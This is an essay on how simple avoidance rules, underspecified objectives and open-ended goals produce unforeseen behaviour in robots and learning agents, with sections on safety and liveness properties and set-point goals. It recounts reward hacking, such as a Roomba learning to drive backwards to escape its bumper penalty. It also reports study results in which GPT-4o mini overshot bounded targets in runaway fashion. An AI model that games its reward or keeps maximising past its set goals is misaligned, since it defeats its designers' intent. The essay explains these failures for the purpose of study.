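# Open-ended goals and emergent behaviour from simple rules such as collision avoidance

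## The claim, and the terms it depends on

Engineers usually instruct moving machines not to hit anything. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars have some form of this instruction, and so do the simulated birds and fish that programmers use to study animal groups. The instruction doesn't specify where the machine should go, how fast, or for what purpose. The shape of the room, the machine's own body, the other machines nearby or the way it learned then determines these things.

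The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, connected it to a neural network (a program that adjusts itself from experience), hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

Cases like this lie behind a general thesis about what can happen when a designer gives a simple avoidance instruction to parts that interact and adapt. The thesis makes three claims: the resulting behaviour can be complex, the designer can fail to foresee it, and part of the reason is that the instruction names no target, meaning no outcome to bring about. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an intricate pattern can be easy to foresee and a machine with a definite target can still surprise its makers.

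### The three claims

Robots that sort objects are a good example of complex behaviour from simple rules. *From Bricks to Brains* (Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson, 2010) describes a 1999 experiment in which the roboticists Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish let ten robots loose among coloured Frisbees. Each robot had a gripper and three rules. If it held a Frisbee and met an obstacle, it turned away in a random direction. If it held a Frisbee and met another Frisbee, it pulled its own back by a distance that depended on the colour, dropped it and turned away. If it held nothing, it drove forward. The Frisbees ended up in a single cluster, with one colour in the middle and another in a rough ring around it. No rule specified a cluster or a ring, and the robots sent each other no messages. But Holland and Melhuish were looking for rules that would sort the Frisbees, and tried several sets, so the experiment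 supports the claim about complexity much better than the claim about unpredictability.

Evidence of unpredictability has to concern what people can work out beforehand. In a study of how bee swarms regulate their temperature, Camazine (1994) considered computer simulation crucial because the outcome is hard or impossible to predict when large numbers of units interact, even in quite simple ways. Parwani (2002), in *Complexity*, similarly concludes from simulations in general that collective behaviour is difficult to deduce from the parts without a computer. This unpredictability is fairly modest, since anyone who runs the simulation finds out what happens in it. Some surprise may also be acceptable. Ronald and Sipper (2001) contrast industrial robots, from which engineers demand no surprises, with autonomous robots, which Ronald and Sipper associate with a mild form of surprise called "unsurprising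 surprise".

The claim about the missing target is harder to isolate. DeepMind (2020) points out that a designer describing a desired outcome can easily omit a criterion, and that the broader description may then allow a degenerate solution, one that fits the description but misses the purpose. Such an objective is underspecified, meaning that many behaviours satisfy it equally well and not all of them are wanted. This explains how an omission allows bad results, but it doesn't show that the omission caused any particular surprise, because the body and the surroundings also affect behaviour. The Roomba's odd solution, for example, depended on a missing bumper as well as a missing criterion.

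Dawson and colleagues also describe machines that do have a target, a group of small robots from the work of Kube and Bonabeau that push a large box towards a spotlight. A robot touching the box pushes if it can see the spotlight, and otherwise moves off to find another place along the side. The box veers, stops and starts again, but it reaches the light, and when the experimenters switch on a different spotlight, the robots regroup and push it there. If nobody lit a spotlight, the same rules would mean that no robot ever pushed, and each would keep moving from place to place around the box until its battery ran out, which is another outcome nobody asked for. This is an inference from the rules, not something Kube and Bonabeau tested, but it illustrates the claim that without a target, circumstances determine the outcome as well as the route.

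### Terms

The argument needs a small vocabulary, most of it standard in robotics and machine learning.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Base rule | A simple instruction built into an agent, on which its more complex behaviour rests | "If the bumper closes, back up and turn" |
| Avoidance rule | A base rule that forbids a state without naming a state to reach | "Touch nothing" |
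| Target | The outcome, or range of outcomes, that a rule or goal tells an agent to bring about | "Be at the charging dock" |
| Policy | The mapping from what an agent perceives to what it does | Wall on the left, turn right; nothing near, go straight |
| Cost function | A formula that scores outcomes, which a learning agent tries to make as low as possible | One point for each collision |
| Local information | What an agent can sense from where it is | A driver sees the car in front and not the start of the jam |
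| Feedback | An effect of an action that comes back to influence later action | A heater warms a room until the thermostat cuts it off |

People easily confuse a base rule with a policy. In a hand-programmed robot, the policy is just the base rules working together, and the programmer can read it. A learning agent arrives at its policy through training. Its designer writes the cost function but often cannot directly inspect the resulting policy.

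CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* explains the scoring with a program that solves CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. The lower the number that the formula returns, the closer the program is to the objective its makers specified, in this case a low probability of misjudging whether a tile contains the object. A reward is the same thing with the sign reversed. One could write the Roomba's cost as

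C = b − kv

where b is the number of bumper hits, v is the speed and k is a positive number that fixes how much speed counts. Driving backwards keeps b at zero whatever the robot runs into. Only the loss of speed in a crash would count against it, and the owner's actual wish, a robot that finds its way round the furniture, appears nowhere in the formula.

Feedback between agents often passes through their environment. When one of the box-pushing robots turns the box, another may lose sight of the spotlight, leave, and return on a different side, where its pushing turns the box again. Biologists and roboticists use the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination, in which agents influence one another by changing a shared environment, without signalling to one another. Each robot has only local information, but its actions depend on what the others have done.

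### Simon's ant

The best-known argument that complex behaviour need not come from a complex agent is in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to exchange information with another ant. He draws the ant's path and imagines showing the unlabelled drawing to a friend, who might take it for the track of a slalom skier, a boat beating upwind or a student's search for a proof in geometry.

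The ant takes a crooked path because it has a general sense of where home is but can't foresee obstacles, so it deals with each one as it comes. Simon concludes that the ant, considered only as something that behaves, is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of its behaviour over time is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment". He treats this as an empirical hypothesis, which could be tested by giving an artificial ant a similar size, similar senses and a few rules (climb steep slopes obliquely, go round what you cannot cross) and comparing its behaviour with a real ant's. The ant's cells are complicated, but he thinks this may hardly matter to how it moves about a beach.

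The roboticists Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005) agree in *New Robotics* that complicated behaviour does not imply a complicated mechanism, but they locate the complexity in the interaction of agent and environment. In a separate essay, Pfeifer calls it a category error to reduce behaviour to internal mechanism. Locating the complexity in the interaction is safer because the beach alone does not determine the ant's path. A wheeled robot following the same rules on the same beach would get stuck where the ant climbs.

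Weizenbaum (1975), himself a computer scientist, was much more hostile. He cited the ant hypothesis as an explicit case of scientists deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account. The complaint has some merit against the next step in Simon's chapter, where he replaces "ant" with "man". To make this substitution work, Simon considers only human thinking and counts a person's memory as part of the environment the person adapts to. If everything learned belongs to the environment, what remains inside the person will look simple almost by definition. The same caution applies to learning machines, because a short learning rule can produce an enormous policy, and the length of the rule does not then show how complicated the trained agent is.

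The ant example supports only one of the three claims, the one about complexity. The ant has a target, its home, so the example gives no evidence about what happens without one. Its path is also predictable in principle, because an observer with a map of the beach and a list of the ant's rules could trace most of it in advance. Simon does mention that an ant with such a short horizon is easy to trap in a deep detour, a weakness that will matter for machines.

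### Complex adaptive systems

Unlike the pebbles an ant walks round, other agents move. When a robot swerves, it changes the situation of the robot next to it, which swerves in turn. If the robots also learn, each has neighbours whose behaviour keeps changing. Such a collection is usually called a complex adaptive system, meaning a system of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. The computer scientist John Holland, who did much to establish the idea, describes these systems in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) as having many components that "adapt or learn as they interact".

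Parwani notes that there is no uniformly accepted definition of a complex system. His own requires many interacting components and behaviour that is interesting but not an obvious consequence of the known interactions, so having many parts is not enough. He concedes that this definition is vague and that what counts as complex changes as knowledge grows. A century ago the melting or boiling of a substance might have qualified, but physicists have since developed good tools for such systems and no longer commonly call them complex.

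The non-obvious part is usually called emergence, the appearance of a pattern in the whole that is not written into the rules of the parts. Parwani's simple example is temperature, which a gas has but a single molecule does not. Pfeifer and colleagues use the word more loosely, for whatever the designer has not preprogrammed. They treat it as a matter of degree, with behaviour being more emergent the further it is from the designer's decisions. By that measure, an avoidance rule leaves much to emerge, because it fixes little of what the agent does.

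A mechanical clock is neither complex nor adaptive in this sense. Its many parts interact, but the motion of the hands follows plainly from the gears, as the clockmaker intended, and no gear changes how it responds to its neighbour. A market is both complex and adaptive, because no single trader decides the price, and a trader who loses money changes strategy, which moves the price and gives other traders reasons to change theirs.

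People adapt to rules in the same way. AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* recounts that Argentina, around 1900, taxed bachelors to encourage marriage but exempted any man who could prove that a woman had rejected him. Bachelors began paying women to say that they had, which cost less than the tax and gave some women an income. Nobody organised this centrally, but the tax stopped encouraging marriage as intended.

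Simulated flocks and schools are complex, unlike a clock, but they don't adapt as a market does. Parwani describes a school in which each fish follows three rules: stay close to the others, line up with them, and keep some distance from them. The school is complex because it moves in a realistic and complicated way without a leader. But the rules stay the same throughout. Each fish changes direction in response to its neighbours but never changes how it responds, which means its policy is fixed.

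Some definitions blur this distinction. Cascadis' *complex adaptive system*, a glossary entry that draws on a 1992 book by Waldrop, requires only that many agents act in parallel and constantly react to one another, which a simulated school of fish does. Simon also calls his artificial ant's rules "adaptive", although they never change. Holland's wording is stricter and more useful, because the two kinds of system go wrong differently. A programmer who finds a fault in a flock with fixed rules can look up the rule responsible, and the fault will still be there the next day. If the agents learn, their behaviour may have changed by the time anyone has described it.

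Holland, in *Complex Adaptive Systems*, adds that such systems survive only by continually adapting to an environment of "perpetual novelty". Much of traditional mathematics is about finding fixed points, states in which a system settles down, and he thought it offered few tools for systems that stay far from equilibrium throughout their history. He proposed relying more on computer models.

### Where the ideas came from

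Several fields arrived at these ideas separately. Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, took shape in the 1940s and produced some of the first robots that followed simple rules. The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built "tortoises" that approached moderate light, backed away from strong light and steered off obstacles. Simon mentions one that explored a surface and periodically returned to its nest to recharge its batteries. The tortoises' few rules stayed the same. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby's homeostat, from the same period, was adaptive in the stricter sense, because when a disturbance unbalanced it, it changed its own internal connections until it reached a stable arrangement.

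The sociologist Walter Buckley coined the phrase "complex adaptive system" in 1968, a year before Simon's ant appeared in print. Holland came to the subject by reading evolutionary biology, economics, game theory and control theory. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), an article on his legacy, credits him with recognising that adaptation was central to these fields. His *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) stated the point generally, and *Hidden Order* (1995) brought it to a wider public.

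In the 1980s Christopher Langton and others started a field they called artificial life. Principia Cybernetica Web describes its aim as building programs and robots with lifelike properties such as reproduction, swarming and co-evolution. Tom Ray's program Tierra contained an evolving ecosystem of predators, parasites and prey. Some writers on AI safety have since borrowed from this tradition, mainly for its warning that new behaviour can "switch on" as a system grows, so a large system may be unsafe even if a small one works safely.

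## What the rule "avoid collisions" leaves open

In computer science, a rule that only forbids something, such as "avoid collisions", is a safety property. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. Lamport was writing about programs whose parts run side by side and share memory. The parts can take turns in too many different orders for anyone to test them all, so he set out a way to prove such programs correct by proving both kinds of property. Most people now describe safety as something "bad" never happening and liveness as something "good" eventually happening, but Lamport's definitions use neither word, and the distinction applies equally well to events that nobody cares about.

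### Safety and liveness

In Lamport's simplest example, a producer process puts messages into a store that holds at most b of them, and a consumer process takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below zero or rises above b. He proves it by showing that the property holds at the start and that no single step by either process can make it false.

The safety proof also covers runs in which only one process ever executes. If only the producer runs, it fills the store, finds it full, and keeps checking forever. No process receives a message, but the store never overflows. Lamport has to exclude such runs before he can prove any liveness property.

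The same two steps show that a robot that never moves can avoid collisions as well as the most skilful driver. Suppose it starts out touching nothing, in a room where nothing else moves. If it touches nothing at one moment and stays where it is, it touches nothing at the next, so it never collides.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two ideas precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and count a run that stops as one that repeats its last state forever, so that a parked robot has an execution like any other. A property P is simply a set of executions. Their definitions then come to this:

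- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that brings it into P.

A robot that hits a chair at its twelfth step has permanently broken the collision rule, and an observer can point to the step where it happened. But if a robot is required to reach its charging dock eventually, no finite delay breaks the requirement, because the robot might still get there.

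Alpern and Schneider's main result is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a delivery robot that must reach the door without ever hitting anything, avoiding collisions is the safety property and reaching the door is the liveness property. To prove the result for any property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P. In the delivery case, as long as the door stays within reach, Q contains every execution without a collision, including those in which the robot stays parked or circles the room forever. Let L contain all executions except those that are in Q but not in P. The intersection of Q and L is then exactly P.

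It remains to show that L is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in Q but outside P. Forbidding that beginning would remove those continuations from Q and leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. But Q is the smallest safety property that contains P, so no such beginning exists.

The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that every execution satisfies. A rule against collisions excludes some executions, so it cannot also require that something eventually happen.

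Some safety properties rule out idleness. "Never stay in the same place for two steps running" excludes the parked robot, and it is a safety property because an observer can see the moment at which a robot breaks it. "Reach the dock within sixty steps" is a safety property for the same reason. The parked robot satisfies the collision rule because that rule forbids only contact. A designer can add a rule against parking, but that still leaves open what the robot does instead.

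### Two robots in a corridor

A small example shows how much the rule leaves open. A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with robot A in cell 2 and robot B in cell 3. Each turn, both robots move at once, and each may step left, stay, or step right, which makes nine possible joint moves.

| | B steps left | B stays | B steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A steps left** | A in 1, B in 2 | A in 1, B in 3 | A in 1, B in 4 |
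| **A stays** | Collision in 2 | A in 2, B in 3 | A in 2, B in 4 |
| **A steps right** | Collision as they swap | Collision in 3 | A in 3, B in 4 |

Three of the nine are collisions, if a swap of places counts as one. The other six satisfy the rule equally well. The robots can both stand still, both move left, both move right, or move apart in three different ways, and someone who knows only the rule has no reason to expect one of these more than another.

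Destinations narrow the choice. If B has to reach cell 4 on this turn, three of the six joint moves remain, and they differ only in what A does. If A also has to reach cell 1, only one remains. But if A has to reach cell 4 and B cell 1, no sequence of moves will work, because neither robot can pass the other. Alpern and Schneider's theorem shows that a designer can split any requirement into a safety part and a liveness part, but a robot may be unable to satisfy two parts that a designer puts together. Some robots freeze in crowds for this reason.

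The six permitted moves are also joint moves, and each robot controls only its own half. Suppose A must avoid a collision whatever B does. Stepping right is safe only if B steps right too. Staying put is safe unless B steps left, and the parked robot was safe only because nothing else in the room moved. Only stepping left is safe in every case, and by the same reasoning B can be sure only if it steps right. If both robots follow this policy, they will back away to the ends of the corridor, although neither has any reason to be there.

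### What the wording does not define

Counting the swap as a collision was a choice, because the rule "avoid collisions" does not define a collision. If a collision means ending a turn in the same cell, the swap is legal and seven moves are allowed. If no robot may enter a cell that the other occupied at the start of the turn, four are allowed. If the robots must keep an empty cell between them, three are allowed, and standing still breaks the rule because the robots start side by side.

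The rule also doesn't specify what the robot must not collide with. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has to touch the floor and the dust. Even after a designer has decided which objects the robot must avoid, the robot needs some way to recognise them. Pfeifer and Bongard (2006), in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, describe a group of robots that a researcher named Kunz programmed to move as a flock. Each robot had to recognise the others, so Kunz wrapped them all in wide bands of brightly coloured tape. The flock held together in the laboratory and in the public arena the night before the event. During the event it often broke up, and some robots headed for the edge, because children in the audience were wearing the same bright colours and the robots responded to the children as if they were other robots.

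A third gap is how far ahead a robot should look. In the corridor, looking one turn ahead is enough because the robots can stop instantly. A real robot that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At two metres per second, with braking of one metre per second squared, that distance is two metres. If the robot checks only the next metre, it will detect an obstacle too late to stop. Looking further ahead helps with walls, but with other moving robots it also means guessing where they will be.

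The rule also doesn't settle who gives way. When robots A and B are in cells 2 and 3, either can retreat while the other stays, and the rule allows both options. If both advance, each leaving the other to give way, they collide as they try to swap cells. If both retreat, both lose progress. Road traffic has separate priority rules for this purpose, which nobody could derive from the aim of avoiding crashes alone.

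Finally, the rule leaves open how much time A should give up to avoid a possible collision. Suppose a retreat loses A one unit of time, a collision is as bad as losing c units, and A estimates the probability that B will step left as p. Staying put then has an expected loss of pc units, so A does better to retreat whenever pc is greater than 1. If c is 100, A should retreat when p exceeds one per cent, and if c is a million, when p exceeds one in a million. Someone who says "avoid collisions" has not given a value for c. If the instruction is absolute, c is infinite, and A must retreat whenever it cannot rule out that B will step left.

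Building a working robot settles all these points, which a sentence in English can leave open. The robot's bumper responds at a certain pressure, its sensors reach a certain distance, and its program does something when two robots meet, even if the programmer never considered the case.

### Away from something, or towards something

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier (not the roboticist Christian Scheier, discussed below) draw a similar distinction between human goals, which they describe as feedback loops. A person with an approach goal compares the present state with a desired one and acts to reduce the difference. With an avoidance goal, the person acts to get further from an unwanted state. An avoidance goal doesn't specify where to go instead, and in Carver and Scheier's account an approach goal often takes over and supplies the direction. One of their examples is a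 teenager who rejects the parents' values. Many ways of life would satisfy that wish, but the teenager usually finds a group of friends and begins to conform to them.

The geometry is similar for a robot on an open floor. Only one heading leads straight to a charging dock, but any heading within a half circle takes the robot further from an object it has to avoid. A person nearly always has other goals to act on, while a robot has only those that someone built into it or that it acquired in training. If it has none, something other than a goal has to determine its heading.

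*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, uses thought experiments about toy carts to show how little machinery avoidance needs. One of the simplest carts has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the cart swings right, away from the lamp. As the light fades, the cart slows down and ends up in some dim place. The wiring doesn't specify which dim place, because that depends on where the lamps are and where the cart started. If the wires cross over, so that each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up.

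Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, but these are an observer's words for two ways of wiring a cart. If the lamp is exactly straight ahead, both sensors receive the same light, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the "coward" drives into the lamp. This effect of the wiring becomes important with real robots.

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that avoided collisions, then added ways for them to choose where to go. He arranged a robot's control program in layers, getting each to work before adding the next. The lowest layer kept the robot from touching things. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for nearer objects, and added the forces together. With this layer alone, his robot Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away, steering around obstacles.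 A second layer made it set off in a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it look for distant places and head towards them. The lowest layer kept running and adjusted the chosen course to avoid obstacles.

Brooks's layers resemble the division into safety and liveness, although he had no proof that his robot, Allen, would always satisfy either. They also show that motion and direction can be added separately. The wandering layer kept Allen moving but gave it no destination, which came only with the third layer.

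### What fills the gap

When no target determines what a robot with an avoidance rule does, five other things can: its surroundings, its body and sensors, the other agents, the starting conditions, and whatever it has learned. Braitenberg's cart depends on three of them. In the corridor, the starting position affects whether the robots can collide on the first move. From cells 2 and 3, three of the nine joint moves are collisions, but if the robots start at the two ends, each has only two moves and none of the four combinations is a collision. Learning differs from the other four because it changes the agent itself, as when the Roomba described earlier learned to drive backwards.

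The best-known demonstration of the first two uses the Didabots, small teaching robots at the University of Zurich. Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst reported the experiment in *Exploiting Physical Constraints* (1996), and Pfeifer and Scheier explain how it works in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (1998). The robots drove around an arena scattered with styrofoam cubes. A very small neural network in effect gave each robot one rule: turn right if a sensor on the left detects something, and turn left if a sensor on the right does. The designers intended this rule for avoiding obstacles. After about twenty minutes, most of the cubes stood in a few heaps, and the rest lay along the walls.

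The heaps formed because the robots' infrared sensors pointed to the sides and covered only a limited angle, so a robot could not detect a cube directly in front of it. When it met one head-on, it pushed the cube along until a sensor detected a second cube to one side. The robot then turned away, leaving the first cube next to the second. Two cubes together make it more likely that a robot will leave a third one there, so heaps grow. Pfeifer and Scheier point out that this probability rises because the arena has changed, even though the robots have not.

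The size of the cubes also mattered. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014) note in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* that the objects could be no wider than the distance between the two sensors. A wider cube would presumably have triggered a sensor, making the robot turn away instead of pushing. Pfeifer and Scheier make a similar point with Simon's ant. An ant a hundred times larger, following the same rules from the same starting point, would cross the beach in a nearly straight line, because the pebbles would no longer be obstacles.

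Walls also affect where heaps form. Song, Kim and Shell, in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, observe that a wall acts much like a very large heap. They ran three ninety-minute trials with five robots and twenty square boxes in an eight-sided arena. The robots drove straight ahead and made a random turn whenever something pressed the bumper. Heaps formed every time, but mostly against the walls, where flat-sided boxes are hard to dislodge. The researchers then gave the robots one extra sensor and two new routines, for following walls and for striking a box at its corner to pry it loose. With two robots using one routine and three using the other, a single large heap formed in the middle of the arena in all three trials.

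The number of robots also affects the result, but accounts of the Didabots differ slightly on why. Gauci and colleagues report that Maris and te Boekhorst saw no clustering with only one robot. Pfeifer and Bongard, who call the machines "Swiss robots", write that a single robot would in theory build the same heaps, only much more slowly. In practice, they say, a lone robot often gets stuck, but in a group another robot eventually bumps it free.

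The two accounts are compatible if the lone robots got stuck before any heap could form. The explanation of how the cubes come together does not require a second robot, since one robot could carry every cube in turn. If Pfeifer and Bongard are right, the robots help by keeping each other moving, although this is not part of the avoidance rule. They accept calling this "cooperation" as long as we remember that the cooperation exists only in the mind of the observer.

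### Whether the heaps come from a faulty sensor

A sceptic could say that the Didabots show only what happens when somebody mounts the sensors badly. If the robots had been able to detect the cubes in front of them, they would have turned away and left the cubes where they were. Maris and te Boekhorst come close to conceding this in their subtitle, where they describe heap formation "through behavioral error".

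Pfeifer and Scheier report that with the same neural network but the sensors moved to the front, the robots avoid the cubes most of the time and no longer form heaps. The rule alone therefore does not produce heaps, and one cannot tell from the rule whether heaps will form.

"Fault" is also not quite the right word, because each sensor correctly registered whatever came within its range. The problem was a mismatch between the rule in English and the rule in the network. A robot that pushes a cube across the floor breaks the English rule, "do not run into things", while obeying the network's rule, "turn away from whatever a sensor detects". The Didabots are therefore good evidence that a rule's effect can change when an engineer puts it into a body, but not that robots which really do avoid collisions will build heaps, because these robots collided with cubes all the time.

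The robots of Song and colleagues help to show how general the effect is. In the first set of trials, before the researchers added the extra sensor, the robots detected boxes only with a bumper. A single box was too light to press it, but two or more together were heavy enough. A robot therefore pushed one box along without registering it, then turned away when it met a second. Heaps can thus form without a blind spot, as long as the robots detect groups of objects but not single ones.

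Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, had deliberately given their robots a threshold similar to the one that arose by accident in the Didabots' construction. A switch closed when a robot was pushing more than a certain number of objects, which helped the robots gather 81 scattered objects into one pile.

Gauci and colleagues removed the blind spot by giving each robot a single forward-facing sensor, which registered whether it was pointing at an object, another robot or nothing. In ten trials with five robots and twenty objects, an average of 86.5 per cent of the objects were in one cluster after ten minutes. In simulation, even a single robot could cluster the objects. But this does not answer the sceptic, because the robots could detect what they were pushing and the researchers had used an evolutionary search to find control settings that brought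 the objects together quickly and compactly.

A fairer test would use robots that can sense what is ahead, with a rule against having anything there and no instruction about heaps. *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise* (2024) comes closest. It describes simulated robots on a grid with movable blocks, which develop behaviour that makes their predictions of their own sensor readings come true. The experimenters can steer the result by fixing some of the predictions in advance. When they fixed predictions to encourage clusters, the outcome still depended on how densely robots filled the grid. No clusters formed at the lowest density. At an intermediate density, clusters formed in one run on the smaller grid and in about half of the runs on the larger one.

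In another scenario, the experimenters fixed the prediction that there would be no blocks in front of a robot, which comes close to an avoidance rule. The robots tended to spread out to places where they perceived neither blocks nor one another. Pushing blocks together can clear space, so the prediction gave the robots an additional but weak reason to group them. It was weak because, where robots were sparse, the blocks' initial arrangement could already leave an isolated place for every robot, so they didn't need to move any blocks.

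The sceptic is therefore largely right about heaps. But the rule still leaves a gap, because even robots that know exactly where everything is, as in the corridor example, have six moves open to them.

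## Three meanings of "open-ended goal"

The rule that left two robots with six permitted moves in a corridor is open-ended because it doesn't specify a target. People also call a goal open-ended if it has no stopping point, so that more is always better, as in "earn as much as you can". In artificial life and machine learning, researchers use the word for a process that has to keep producing something new. These senses are easy to confuse because a goal such as "keep finding new designs" fits all three, though most goals don't.

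| Goal | Target | Can an agent fully meet it? | Must the results stay new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not touch anything" | None | Yes | No |
| "Minimise the probability of a collision" | None, only a direction | Not while it moves | No |
| "Keep the room at 20 degrees" | 20 degrees | Yes | No |
| "Keep finding new designs" | None | No | Yes |

Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a bounded goal, meaning one that an agent can fully meet, after which further effort brings no gain. A thermostat may control the heater for decades because the room keeps losing heat in cold weather, but whenever the room is at 20 degrees, more heat would make it too warm. A goal can therefore last indefinitely without being open-ended in any of these senses.

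### From touching nothing to minimising risk

A robot either touches something or it doesn't, so "do not touch anything" has no degrees. The parked robot described earlier meets the goal completely, and parking further from the wall would not meet it any better.

The goal "minimise the probability of a collision" can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose that a robot crossing a room at v metres per second has a collision probability of 0.01v². The risk is 1 per cent at one metre per second, 0.25 per cent at half that speed and 0.01 per cent at a tenth of it. If the robot need not reach the far side, the best speed is zero. If it must get there eventually, the problem has no solution, because halving any speed above zero makes the crossing safer.

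The formula is a simplification, since a slow robot in a busy room gives people more time to walk into it. Even a parked robot can therefore lower its risk of collision by retreating into a cupboard, and lower it again by blocking the door. If the risk is 1 per cent, these steps can lower it by at most one percentage point, but there may always be some risk left to reduce.

Changing a few words has turned a bounded goal into an unbounded one, and designers can easily do this without noticing. A robot with imperfect sensors can never be certain that it will touch nothing, so it is natural to express the rule as a probability. A threshold, such as "Keep the probability of a collision below one in a million per hour", makes the goal bounded again, because a robot whose risk is one in two million per hour has already met it.

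### Set points, diminishing returns and no limit

Three formulas show the difference between wanting a certain amount of something and wanting as much as possible. Let x be the amount an agent has and x* its target, called the set point. The score −(x − x*)² is highest when x equals x* and falls on either side. The score log(1 + x) keeps rising as x grows, but more and more slowly, which economists call diminishing returns. The score x rises at a constant rate. The comparison below uses a set point of 20 and natural logarithms.

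| x | −(x − 20)² | log(1 + x) | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −100 | 2.40 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.04 | 20 |
| 40 | −400 | 3.71 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −960,400 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

If an agent already has 20 units, adding one more loses it a point under the first formula, gains it about 0.05 under the second, and gains it a point under the third. Only the first formula gives the agent a reason to stop. The diminishing returns in the second give it a reason to turn to something else, but they don't provide a stopping point, because every doubling of 1 + x adds another 0.69 however much the agent has.

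In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue from biology that many AI goals should have set points. Living things keep their internal conditions within a range (homeostasis), and an excess harms what the organism was trying to secure. The three researchers recommend diminishing returns for money and other resources that people want mainly as means, which have no such range. Pihlakas expects set points to lower the stakes of each goal and so weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour.

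The case is strongest when an agent has several goals at once. Suppose one quantity is 10 units from its set point, another is 2 units from its own, and the agent tries to minimize the sum of the squared distances. Moving the first quantity one unit closer reduces the total by 19, while moving the second one unit closer reduces it by 3, so the agent attends first to whichever is furthest out of range. If the agent instead tried to maximize the sum of the two quantities, a unit of either would always count the same. It could put all its effort into whichever was easier to obtain and never have a reason to switch.

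### Agents that aim at a level

An older alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough. But an agent told to collect at least four apples can still collect a thousand, because that also meets the goal. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, instead gives its agents an exact target, which it calls an aspiration. The agents must make the expected total of some quantity, meaning the average over everything that might happen, equal to this target.

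Some plan can achieve this whenever the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could bring about, provided the agent's model of the world is correct. If m is the lowest expected total, M the highest and a the aspiration, the agent can follow the maximising plan with probability (a − m)/(M − m) and the minimising plan otherwise. The expected total is then a.

As SatisfIA points out, this method would be catastrophic in practice. An agent that had to restore the Earth's average temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In a room, a heating system could toss a coin between 0 and 40 degrees and correctly report an expected temperature of 20. The squared score would not allow this, because both outcomes score −400. In general,

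E[(x − x*)²] = (E[x] − x*)² + Var(x)

where E means the expected value and Var(x), the variance, measures how widely the outcomes spread. An aspiration for the average controls the first term on the right and leaves the second free.

SatisfIA's actual method therefore avoids extreme actions. At each step, the agent picks one action that would tend to fall short of the aspiration and one that would tend to exceed it, then chooses between them with probabilities set so that the average result matches the aspiration. It then works out a new aspiration for the situation it has reached.

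The project illustrates this with an agent shopping for apples. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys either three apples or six. If it has to bring home four on average, it has two options. It can walk, then buy three with probability 2/3 and six otherwise, or it can take public transport and buy six if it arrives in time. Both plans average four apples, but the first has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 8. A maximiser would have no such choice, since only walking and buying six gives the highest average. An agent with an aspiration can pick the plan for which the number of apples varies less, or the one that changes its surroundings least.

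The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. SatisfIA assumes that the decision procedure is written by hand rather than learned in training, which rules out agents that consist of a single large neural network. Its proof also requires a correct model of the world. The method is a proposal for building a certain kind of agent and doesn't explain how to give set points to existing language models.

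### How language models handled set points

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded goals when the instructions state them plainly. They used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in experiments of ten runs with 100 steps each. In the simplest version, both models mostly succeeded in holding one number near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model saw the current state, its past actions and a reward that fell as the number moved away from the target.

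The next version had two independent numbers, each with a target of 100. The model could add to either but could not subtract, so if a number rose too high, the model had to wait for the random changes to bring it down. Both models often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 above target. In another, it added 15 at one step, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and with a few interruptions kept increasing the amount until it was adding 325 at a step. The second number finished 10,978 above target and the first only 3 above, which gives a score of about minus 120 million on the squared formula.

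The models could wait, since they had done so with a single number. GPT-4o mini also waited during part of one failed run, mostly leaving the second number alone while it fell from 48 above target to 31 above. The model then began adding 5 at every step.

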